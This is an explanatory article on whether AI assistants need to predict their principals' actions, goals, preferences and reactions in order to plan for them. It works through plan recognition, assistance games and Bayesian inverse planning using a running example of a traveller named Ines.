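# Predicting what people will do next: whether AI assistants need it to plan on their behalf

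## What would an assistant have to predict about a person in order to plan for them?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, called its *principal*, such as answering mail, buying tickets, keeping a calendar or writing software. For decades assistants did roughly one thing per command. Today's assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can also operate other software. People often give them a broad task and let them choose the steps, and some assistants also look for work that nobody has given them. How well those steps turn out can depend on what the principal wants and does afterwards. For example, booking a hotel room wastes money if the principal then stays at home. Researchers have built programs that try to work out what a person is trying to do since the 1980s, but how much an assistant needs to do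 this is a separate and less settled question.

Planning means choosing the sequence of actions with the best expected result, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ines may go to Porto next week. Her assistant can reserve a room for €80 with no refund, or the same room for €100 with free cancellation. If $p$ is the probability that she goes, the non-refundable room costs €80 whether or not she goes, and the cancellable one costs $100p$ euros on average, so the cancellable room is cheaper on average when $p$ is below 0.8.

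Four terms describe the parts of such a problem. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, call it an agent's "rulebook". Ines and her assistant each have one, though Ines has never written hers down. A *reward* is a number for how good or bad a step and its result are. A *belief* is the set of probabilities that the assistant assigns to the principal's possible goals, which it cannot see directly. The *human model* is the assistant's estimate of the principal's policy, given what she wants. For example, it includes how likely Ines would be to take the seven o'clock train if she had to be in Porto by noon.

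With these terms Gori and colleagues define the best assistance as the assistant policy that earns the user the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_U,\,\pi_A}\Big[\sum_k r_{U,k}\Big]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_U$ the user's, and $r_{U,k}$ the user's reward at step $k$. Prediction comes up because the expression includes the user's own policy. If Ines behaved differently, a different assistant might serve her best. The definition leaves open how an assistant should find the right policy and whether it has to model her to do so.

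### Four things to predict

"Predicting the principal" can mean at least four things, and Ines's trip to Porto pulls them apart.

Her *next action* is the most concrete. On the first Monday of every month she buys a ticket for the seven o'clock train. The assistant has seen two possible reasons in her mail, a client and her mother, and gives each a probability of one half. A forecast of the action averages over the goals:

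$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

If she would take that train with probability 0.95 whichever of the two reasons she had, the assistant can predict with probability 0.95 that she will take it, even though its guess about her goal is no better than chance.

Now reverse the case. Ines has written that she must be at a wedding in Porto at noon on Saturday, so the assistant knows the *goal*. She might still take the train, drive, or share a cousin's car, and nothing in the goal settles which. (Working back from actions to goals, by asking which goal would make the actions sensible, is called inverse planning.)

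*Lasting preferences* apply from one trip to the next. Ines dislikes early starts, pays extra for a quiet room, and would give up about €30 for an extra hour of sleep. An assistant could know all of this without knowing that she has a trip coming up. If it knew only about the wedding, it couldn't choose between two trains that both arrive on time, because it would also need to know how much an hour of sleep is worth to her.

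The last thing to predict is Ines's reaction to what the assistant does. If it puts a hold on a room, she may confirm it, look for another, or stop comparing hotels because she thinks the booking is taken care of. The assistant could learn from a log of past holds that she confirms nine in ten without learning why. Even if it knew her taste in hotels perfectly, it might not know whether she would be annoyed to find one already booked. Records of her behaviour from before she had an assistant are of limited help, because she had no assistant's actions to react to then. Gori and colleagues include these reactions in their model as alternating turns, in which the user sees what the assistant did and may encourage it, correct it, or learn to work around it.

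A model of the principal may also have to cover what they do not know. Gori and colleagues describe the general case, in which an assistant foresees that a user will choose poorly because they lack a crucial piece of information. If the line to Porto is closed, Ines's goal and preferences are the same whether or not she has heard, but if she hasn't, the best forecast is that she will go to the station.

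### Necessary, useful, sufficient

People who argue about whether assistants should predict what the people they act for will do tend to conflate the claims that prediction is necessary, useful, and sufficient for planning.

A single good plan made without a forecast of what the person will do refutes the claim that planning for someone requires one. If Ines writes "buy me the 9:30 to Porto on Friday, window seat", the assistant still has to compare sellers, pick a card, check for strikes and file the receipt. It can do all this without predicting her next action, her reaction or her reasons for going. If the €80 hotel room has free cancellation, the assistant can also book it without estimating how likely she is to travel. The assistant does predict that she will want the ticket on Friday, but everyone who acts on another person's behalf assumes something of this sort. If planning requires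 no more prediction than that, a designer has no reason to build a model of the person.

An assistant can also improve by trial and error without modelling the user at all. In the version Gori and colleagues describe, it treats the user as part of its surroundings and learns which of its actions tend to precede reward. They point out that if the user changes her habits, the relationship the assistant is trying to learn changes too, and that the assistant cannot easily tell whether a good result came from its own choice or from a user who had learned to hedge against it. These are reasons to think a model of the user is useful, sometimes very useful, but they don't show that one is necessary.

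How useful a forecast is depends on the decision. For the two hotel rates at €80 and €100, the assistant benefits from learning whether $p$ is above or below 0.8, but not from learning whether it is 0.3 or 0.5. A forecast also requires data and computing, and a wrong one can do harm.

A forecast is hardly ever sufficient for the assistant to know what to do. A 0.95 probability that Ines will buy the seven o'clock ticket does not settle whether the assistant should buy it for her. She may take that train only because she has never noticed a later one that also gets her there in time, and she may not have authorised the assistant to spend money. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes Microsoft's effort in the 1990s to make office software recognise when its users needed help. It makes a related distinction between a user's goals, which are the tasks at the focus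 of attention, and the user's needs, which are the information or automated actions that would reduce the time or effort of reaching those goals. Two people with the same goal can have different needs if one of them knows the software well, so an assistant that has correctly identified the goal still has to work out what, if anything, would help.

Each of these claims can be about any of the four objects, so "assistants need to predict people" can mean a dozen things. Evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. For example, a program that correctly predicts a person's next click nine times in ten may be unable to infer that person's goals.

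### Looking ahead and starting unasked

A *reactive assistant* starts work only on a request and aims to fulfil that request. *Proactive assistance* is help that the assistant begins without an explicit request. *Anticipation* means using a forecast of the principal's goals, actions or needs to choose what to do now. The first two terms describe who starts the work and the third describes what goes into the choice, so they are not three stages of sophistication.

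An assistant can act on a prediction about a user while doing exactly what the user asked. If Ines says "book me a flight to Madrid on Thursday", and the assistant sees that she rescheduled three of her last five trips, it can pick a fare that allows changes. Ines started the task and set its goal, and the assistant chose the fare by predicting that she might reschedule.

An assistant can also be proactive without a model of the person. For example, a program can use a calendar rule to warn every user six months before their passport expires. In other cases, the user makes the prediction. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a Google DeepMind study, 16 participants spent a week with software that let them set up AI writing partners and choose each one's role and when it should speak. The software then monitored the text and brought in a partner when support might be useful.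 The researchers found that this customising became "a form of prospective planning", in which the writers thought ahead about the help they would want. Deciding when such an assistant should speak up requires its own rules.

Papers differ in what they mean by "reactive." Gori and colleagues apply it to any assistant whose policy stays fixed during use, including a neural network that takes a user's whole history as input but no longer learns. By their definition, an assistant that regularly offers help without being asked can still count as reactive.

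### From plan recognition to dots

An older name for much of this is *plan recognition*, the task of working out which plan a set of observed actions belongs to. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) gave the field an influential general formulation. The recogniser has a library of plans, each broken down into steps, and looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that would explain everything it has observed. Someone who buys a rail ticket and collects a suit from the cleaner might be planning a holiday and, separately, a job interview, but a trip to a wedding would explain both actions, so the recogniser chooses that single plan. A trip to a funeral would explain them equally well, though, and counting plans can't decide between the two. Later systems used probabilities to compare such explanations.

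Kautz's book chapter setting out the formal theory uses a distinction from earlier work on language. In "intended" recognition, the observer can assume that the person is acting so as to make their intentions clear, as Ines does when she explains her trip to the assistant. In "keyhole" recognition, the observer can't assume this and has only what it happens to see. The difference matters for any assistant that reads mail and calendars in the background, because most of what it sees there was never meant for it.

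*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Laboratory, describes software agents for mail and calendars that predict a user's actions without modeling the user's plans. They learn the user's habits, as a new personal assistant would. Each agent stores every situation it sees together with what the user did. When a new message or invitation arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored situations (five, for example) and predicts the action with the most support among them, giving closer matches more weight. It also computes a confidence, which is high when the matching cases are much closer to the new situation than the conflicting ones are. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action, and above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking. The user sets both thresholds for each type of action and can require more confidence for actions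 that are hard to reverse.

This design does not represent the user's goals. Maes and Kozierok stated that it needs behaviour that repeats a great deal and differs from one user to the next. It would have handled Ines's monthly train well but would not have helped with the wedding.

Lumière reintroduced the user's hidden goal, which the system had to infer. Before building anything, Horvitz and colleagues tested whether people could do this. Subjects worked through tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which the subjects believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could identify goals, but they found it hard and were typically unsure of the goal and of the value of any particular piece of help. Bad advice did harm because subjects took it seriously and tried the features it described. The experts read this as proof that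 they had guessed right and sent more of the same. With practice, the experts gave advice more sparingly and began to write "if you are trying to do x, then...".

The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It turned mouse and keyboard events into signs such as searching through menus, undoing a recent step or pausing after a burst of activity. It fed these into a Bayesian network, a probability model that links causes to their signs. The network gave a probability for each need and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When this second probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window offered assistance. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

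Microsoft shipped a descendant in 1997 as the Office Assistant. It reasoned about far more goals, up to thousands in each application, but with much less evidence, since it used only a few recent actions and kept no lasting profile of the user. Microsoft also left out the part that offered help based on the computed probabilities, so users saw the results of those inferences only when they asked for help. By the definitions above, this part of the product was anticipatory but not proactive. Horvitz and colleagues also mention in passing that instead of inferring goals, a system "can simply ask users".

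Inferred plans reached further into the future in the work of Jean Oh, Felipe Meneguzzi and Katia Sycara at Carnegie Mellon University. Oh, Meneguzzi and Sycara, in *ANTIPA* (2010), describe an agent that fetches information for people under heavy mental load:

- From signs such as search terms and opened documents, it estimates where the user has got to in a task.
- It computes how someone who wants to do well at the task would probably continue, and lays out the likely continuations as a tree.
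- Each predicted action in the tree carries the information it will require, the probability that the user will take it, and a deadline.
- The agent gathers the likeliest and most urgent items in advance, and holds each back until shortly before the user needs it.

ANTIPA also answers direct requests. Its model of the user is separate from its own planning, so it can fetch several things at once while the user works through one step at a time. A later chapter, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Proactive Assistant Agents* (Oh, Meneguzzi and Sycara, 2014), describes proactive assistant systems as ones that predict future user activities the assistant can make easier, and reports uses in emergency response and military peacekeeping. If that description is taken as a definition, a proactive assistant must predict, but if "proactive" means only that the assistant starts the work, whether it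 needs prediction remains an open question.

Proactive assistants have become mass-market products. OpenAI launched its "dots" in September 2026, and *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented them as a rival to Meta's assistant Muse. OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes always-on agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learn a user's preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. They can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In October, Anthropic released its own proactive agent as a research preview for some US subscribers (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). These products draw less on earlier research than one might expect. An's survey of when always-on assistants should step in, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, finds that the literature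 on interruptions from 1999 to 2017 and the work on proactive agents since 2024 have hardly cited each other.

By December OpenAI had extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, promising that they "find ways to help before you ask". The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* require less prediction about the person than that phrase suggests. A dot that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill only has to assume that its principal would rather pay less. One that watches for apartments uses a budget and preferences that the principal could have stated. Another notices that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy. It asks for the principal's approval before starting a refund request, so it doesn't have to predict whether they want one.

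## When does the best plan depend on what the person will do next?

A $300 refund on a television is worth $300 whatever its owner does next week. A hotel room in Porto is worth something only if Ines turns up. Most of the case for giving an assistant a model of its principal comes from tasks like the hotel room, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What the assistant's action achieves depends on what the person does afterwards.
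2. The assistant can't be sure what that will be, so it should choose the action with the highest expected value.
3. That expected value is an average over the things the person might do, each weighted by its probability.
4. Supplying those probabilities takes a human model.

An assistant without a human model therefore can't plan well.

The steps about expected value follow from the definition of planning. Outcomes depend on the person's later actions in some tasks but not in others. They usually do when, as Gori and colleagues put it, control "is shared between the user and a computational agent".

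A forecast of a person's actions improves a plan when those actions change which option is best. If the cheapest room also has free cancellation, an assistant can book it for Ines without estimating how often she cancels. An assistant that learns by trial and error never makes that estimate, so choosing plans by their average results doesn't always require a model of the person.

### Two jobs, an hour each

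Ines and her assistant have two jobs to finish before a client meeting: a cost estimate (task A) and a translated contract (task B). Each job takes an hour, whoever does it, and they can't split a job between them. Both start at nine, and neither sees which job the other has picked until the hour is over. Based on past meetings, the assistant estimates a probability of 0.8 that Ines will start with A.

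They finish in one hour if they pick different jobs, but if they pick the same job, one of them wastes that hour and they need a second hour for the other job.

| The assistant's choice | Ines starts A (0.8) | Ines starts B (0.2) | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task B | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Task A | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.8 hours |
| Coin toss | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

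The assistant knows exactly what Ines wants, which is to have both jobs done as soon as possible. Using the forecast still saves an average of 18 minutes compared with tossing a coin. Predicting what a person will do may therefore help an assistant even when it fully knows their goal.

As with the two hotel rates, a rough forecast is enough. If $q$ is the probability that Ines starts with A, the expected finish is $2-q$ hours when the assistant takes B and $1+q$ when it takes A. B is better whenever $q$ is above one half, so the forecast "she usually does the estimate first" is as useful as a forecast of 0.8. If $q$ is exactly one half, even a perfectly calibrated forecast is no better than choosing by coin flip.

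### The assistance game

In most real tasks the assistant is unsure about the goal as well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a person and a robot, which later papers call an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- a set of states $s$, which describe the world and which both players can see;
- two sets of actions, one for the person ($a_U$) and one for the assistant ($a_A$);
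- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_U, a_A)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$;
- reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the person wants, stay the same throughout, and are visible only to the person;
- a reward $R(s, a_U, a_A; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- starting probabilities for $s$ and $\theta$, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

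At each step both players look at the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although teaching and learning are not separate objectives.

If the person's policy $\pi_U$ stays fixed, the assistant's *best response* is the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Gori and colleagues define the best assistance the same way, but without discounting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation.

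Rohin Shah explained the reduction on the podcast TalkRL. The reward parameters become a hidden part of the state, and the person's behaviour becomes part of how the world changes from one step to the next. In effect, the person stops being a second player and becomes part of the assistant's surroundings, as the weather is for a sailor. The value of an action $a_A$, given the assistant's belief $b$ about what the person wants, is then

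$$Q(b,s,a_A)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\sum_{a_U}\pi_U(a_U\mid s,\theta)\Big[R(s,a_U,a_A;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_U,a_A)\,V(b',s')\Big]$$

The outer sum runs over what Ines might want, and the next one over what she might do if she wanted it. The bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, where $V$ is the value of the best action available there. The new belief $b'$ takes account of what she just did:

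$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_U(a_U\mid s,\theta)$$

The human model $\pi_U$ is therefore used both to weight the possible futures and to infer Ines's goal from her actions. The example of the estimate and the contract has only one possible $\theta$, so the outer sum disappears. The sum over her actions remains, and with a reward of −1 per hour it gives −1.2 for task B.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) made the same observation earlier, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They study a person who picks a goal from a finite list and takes turns with an assistant that can see everything except the goal. They note that even when the assistant knows the goal, its decision problem includes the person's policy, because the person moves after each of the assistant's moves.

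The formula takes $\pi_U$ as given, but a newly installed assistant doesn't have it. Fern and colleagues have the assistant start by assuming that the person is close to rational, then correct that assumption as observations arrive. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) goes further and treats the person's biases as unknown too. The assistant holds beliefs about both what Ines wants and how she tends to err, and it plans with the beliefs it expects to hold later.

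### People who change their behaviour for the assistant

A person with a fixed policy can still react to the assistant, provided the state records what the assistant did. But assuming a fixed policy rules out a person who changes her policy because she knows how the assistant learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a sensible person would do that.

A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If only her own two items counted, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to choose this way would conclude from the two staples that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each,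 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gets 4.1 more from the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate tasks in a way that teaches. In their simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that only collected the most reward. The "people" in this test were algorithms, so it shows that teaching helps the robot but not that real users will teach. The result is another reason to distrust records from before Ines had an assistant, since nothing was learning from her then.

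One response is to plan for both players at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem concerns the best *pair* of policies rather than the best response to a person as she is. They imagine a coordinator who gives the person and the robot their policies before the person learns $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, and the robot can carry out its part of the solution using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, however long the history.

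For the estimate and the contract, though, the coordinator has two equally good answers. Ines can do the estimate while the assistant does the contract, or the other way round, and either way the work takes an hour. If Ines follows one answer and the assistant follows the other, they both start on the same task and the work takes two hours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is infeasible in reality. The best pair of policies shows how much help is possible, but an assistant working with someone who doesn't know her part of the pair still needs some idea of what she will do.

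The coordinator's problem also takes a lot of computation to solve. Each of its moves is a full rule giving the person's action for every possible $\theta$, so with five actions and ten possible goals there are nearly ten million rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also drops the assumption that the person is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times, with preferences that may change between rounds. Its performance measure is "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best pair of policies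 in hindsight would have earned. This is a joint score, so an assistant can do badly on it because the person is hard to coordinate with.

### Where the assistant needs less of a forecast

When a person delegates a task fully, the assistant has to estimate what they value but doesn't have to predict what they will do next. In the second half of the paperclip game, the robot works alone and learns nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is to maximise reward for the average $\theta$ in its belief. If it thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $0$ and $1/3$, it acts as though $\theta$ were $1/6$ and makes 90 staples.

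That works because the game ends when the robot stops. Even if Ines delegates a hotel booking completely, its value still depends on whether she travels. Delegation removes the need to predict what she will do only if nothing she does afterwards changes which result would have been best.

Some actions are useful whichever likely next step the person takes. If both the estimate and the contract need the client's price list, and only the assistant can get it, the assistant should get the list first whichever job Ines starts with. *AssistanceZero* describes a similar case in a house-building game set in Minecraft, where an assistant can usefully dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but needs specific information to add the final decorations. An assistant that waits until it is sure of the goal can't provide this early help.

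The word "likely" is needed here because the price list is useless if Ines cancels the meeting. To be confident that an action is safe, the assistant needs to know at least what she might do, but not the exact probabilities.

A message can also replace the forecast. Suppose the assistant writes "I'll do B" before nine. If Ines heeds the message, she does A and they finish in an hour. They would also finish in an hour if the assistant wrote "I'll do A" and she heeded that, so it no longer needs to know which job she tends to start with.

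It does need to know whether she will heed the message. Let $h$ be the probability that she does, and suppose that otherwise she behaves as before. Then the expected finish is

$$1.2-0.2h \ \text{ after announcing B,}\qquad 1.8-0.8h \ \text{ after announcing A.}$$

At $h=0$ the two differ by 36 minutes, and at $h=0.9$ by less than four, so the old forecast matters less the more reliably Ines responds. Announcing B is never worse than taking B silently. An announcement helps by changing what she does, which is harmless here but won't always be.

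A machine can estimate how readily people go along with help. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for a robot to infer how willing people are to comply with its assistance during a game in which both sides have incomplete knowledge. In the paper's user studies, the method improved the team's performance and people's trust in the robot. So even when an assistant messages her instead of predicting her next action, it can still be worth predicting how she will react.

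If the assistant can see which file Ines opens, it could also wait until she opens one. If that takes five minutes, they finish in 65 minutes, whereas acting at once on the 0.8 forecast takes 72 minutes on average. Waiting is better as long as it takes less than 12 minutes.

### How far ahead does the assistant have to look?

The value formula is hard to compute because it looks ahead through every future step. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant policy in their general model is PSPACE-complete, even if each action always has the same effect. Roughly, this means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast in every case. Fern and colleagues add that the problems in their proof are "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the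 goal until it is too late to help.

They then define a narrower class of problems in which a short-sighted assistant does well. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant offers help with one particular move, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the person then makes that move, they gain one point. The class rests on three restrictions:

- The person is competent, so their moves make sense for their goal even without help.
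- The person always takes help when it fits a move that they would consider good.
- Help that doesn't fit costs nothing and leaves the person exactly where they would have been.

The short-sighted assistant keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done. At each step, it gives every possible move a score, which is the sum of the starting probabilities of the listed goals for which that move would be acceptable. It then offers help with the move that has the highest score. It doesn't consider what it might learn or how the offer will affect later steps.

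Fern and colleagues compare this assistant with one that knows the goal and so never makes an offer that the person turns down. On average, the number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the assistant was to begin with:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejected offers}]\;\le\;\sum_{g}P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}$$

The proof works because each rejection removes at least half of the probability left on the list. If the offered move suited goals with at least half of that probability, all of them are ruled out, because a person with any of those goals would have accepted. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the move the person made instead, because the assistant had offered the move with the largest total. Only goals that fit the person's move stay on the list, so less than half of the probability remains. The true goal is never removed, and its probability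 limits how many halvings are possible. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten bad suggestions. Fern and colleagues also construct a problem of that size in which every assistant, however far it looks ahead, averages at least five.

This is a strong result, but the short-sighted assistant still needs a model of the person. It predicts the person's next move at every step, and it must know which moves a person with each goal would accept. It doesn't need long-range planning. It doesn't even need good starting probabilities, because treating all goals as equally likely still guarantees no more than $\log_2$ of the number of goals.

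The restrictions rule out many cases. An unwanted non-refundable room costs Ines money, and bad advice did harm in the Lumière experiments. The condition that people always accept useful help is also hard to meet. In the example of the estimate and the contract, Ines is no worse off if she and the assistant do the same job than if she did both jobs alone, but she can't see which job the assistant has chosen, so she can't choose the other. If she could see its choice and didn't mind which job she did, the problem would go away, as it does when she heeds an announcement.

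Outside the restricted class, Fern and colleagues have experiments but no comparable guarantee. Their assistant estimated the goal from the person's actions, then used short-sighted rules to choose how to help. It substantially reduced human subjects' work in two game-like settings and compared favourably with a hand-built system in a folder-navigation task. Adding some look-ahead improved the results slightly but took significantly more computing. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built programs could have handled all three tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that short-sighted help is often good enough than that assistants need the full framework.

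### Learning first, or learning while helping

In many designs, one part of the system works out what the person wants, and another part then acts on the answer. Shah calls this *reward learning*, and the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues compares it with *assistance*, in which a single process does both. The two differ in how the system behaves, not in how developers train it. Shah points out on TalkRL that training on human feedback could produce either.

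In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can guess the filling or wait for her. A robot that learns while it helps can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, before Alice gets home, then ask her which filling she wants. If the crust takes 40 minutes, the rest takes 50, and Alice gets home at six, the pie is ready at 6:50, compared with 7:30 if the robot waits for her before starting.

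The combined approach also helps a robot decide what to ask. A household robot that is only learning its owner's preferences could reasonably ask when they like to eat, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if Martians landed, because each answer would be evidence of what the owner values. A robot that is also planning its own work can work out that the answer about Martians is unlikely to affect anything it does, and postpone that question until it becomes relevant.

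The combined approach also lets a robot learn from what people do in the middle of a task. When someone starts collecting ingredients, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner could instead watch someone make a whole cake and then help with the next one.

The two approaches are equivalent if all the communication comes first and the robot then acts alone, as in the paperclip game. Shah and colleagues also considered alternating between ten steps of learning and ten of acting. Shah says this doesn't work, because the acting part still can't make plans that depend on what the learning part will find out later.

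Making the crust early is a good plan only if Alice comes home, wants pie and answers the question. A robot that waits for her answer before it starts risks less on those predictions. The combined approach gets its advantage by planning around what the person will do later, so it relies more on its model of the person.

It is also much harder to compute. Shah says the paper describes what an optimal assistant would do but not how to build one, because a full solution would have to track the probability of every reward function Alice might have. The assistance games researchers had solved before *AssistanceZero* had around ten possible goals or fewer. The Minecraft houses in *AssistanceZero* allow more than $10^{400}$, so an assistant can only handle them by approximation.

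## How can an assistant infer a person's goal from what they do and say?

To update its belief about Ines's goal, an assistant needs the probability that someone with each goal would have done what she just did. That number is hard to come by, because records of past behaviour can't supply it for a trip she makes only once. *Inverse planning* computes it instead, on the assumption that people mostly act in ways that make sense for their goals. It takes four steps:

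1. List the goals the person might have, with a starting probability for each.
2. Make a plan for each goal, and work out what each available action would cost someone who wanted that goal.
3. Score the action the person actually took. If it was cheap for a goal, someone with that goal was likely to take it.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by its score, then rescale so that the results add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

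The scoring step needs a way to turn costs into probabilities. Most work uses the *Boltzmann-rational model*, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of reaching goal $g$ from situation $s$ when the first action is $a$. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost action. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, so behaviour gives no evidence about the goal. As $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to always picking the lowest-cost action. Only differences in cost matter, because an action whose cost is $d$ higher than another's is $e^{\beta d}$ times less likely. The value of $\beta$ also depends on the unit of cost, so a $\beta$ of 1 per minute is not equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1 per euro.

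### A walk through Porto

Ines leaves the station in Porto on foot. Her client's office is several blocks west, and her mother's flat several blocks east. The assistant can see her location and gives each destination a probability of one half.

If she wants the office, walking a block east makes her trip two blocks longer than walking a block west, because she has to come back. The reverse is true if she wants the flat. With $\beta=1$, she walks west with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$ if she wants the office and 0.12 if she wants the flat.

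She walks one block west, and the probability of the office becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.12}=0.88.$$

A second block west raises it to 0.98. With $\beta=0.5$, which describes someone who wanders more, the first block raises it only to 0.73 and the second to 0.88.

The same numbers give a forecast of her next action. After the first block, at $\beta=1$, the probability that she goes west again is an average over the two goals:

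$$0.88\times0.88+0.12\times0.12=0.79$$

If the assistant knew for certain that she wanted the office, its forecast would be only 0.88, because the model allows for detours. The actual forecast is lower because the assistant may be wrong about where she is going.

The assistant can make this forecast even if it has never seen Ines walk in Porto. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, pointed out that an observer can use an inferred goal to predict what someone will do in a new situation or when the constraints change. If roadworks closed the street to the west, the assistant could plan again for each goal and forecast her detour.

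### Where the method comes from

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as an account of how people understand each other. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be heading for her goal erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else. The first explanation corresponds to a model with one fixed goal and noise, the second to a model in which the goal can change, and the third to a model with subgoals.

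An assistant's conclusion depends on the model it uses. Suppose Ines walks a block west and then a block east. If the assistant assumes her goal is fixed, the two blocks cancel out and the probability that she is going to her mother's flat returns to one half. If it assumes a one-in-four chance that she switches destination after each block, the later block counts for more and the probability is 0.77.

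Baker and colleagues tested which model best matched people's own judgments. They showed 16 participants animations of figures moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The model with changing goals fitted the ratings best, ahead of a much simpler rule that the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards.

One pair of mazes shows why the method has to plan and can't rely on direction alone. In both, the figure took the same path around a wall, but in one maze the wall had a gap. Early in the path, participants rated a goal that the figure could have reached through the gap as less likely in that maze, where walking around the wall was not an efficient way to get there. These experiments support inverse planning as a description of how people judge goals in mazes. They don't measure how often the method is right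 about real people, because the figures followed paths that the researchers had drawn.

Computer scientists arrived at a similar method from plan recognition. Kautz and Allen's recogniser needed a library of plans written in advance. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what actions do, which planning software can use to build plans for any listed goal. The program kept a goal if at least one optimal plan for it fitted everything observed. This method assumes that the person is perfectly rational, so a single detour can eliminate every goal on the list.

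A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, changed the yes-or-no test into a probability. For each goal $G$, an ordinary planner runs twice. It finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the best plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the cost $c(G,\bar O)$ of the best plan that doesn't. The two costs give the odds of seeing those actions:

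$$\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\bar O\mid G)}=e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)]}$$

After Ines's first block west, the cost difference for the office is −2, which again gives 0.88. The plan only has to contain the observed actions in the right order, so the method also works when the observer has missed some actions.

The formula uses the best plan to represent all the others. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits what the person did, the formula gives the observation a probability of one half, although it should be one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation.

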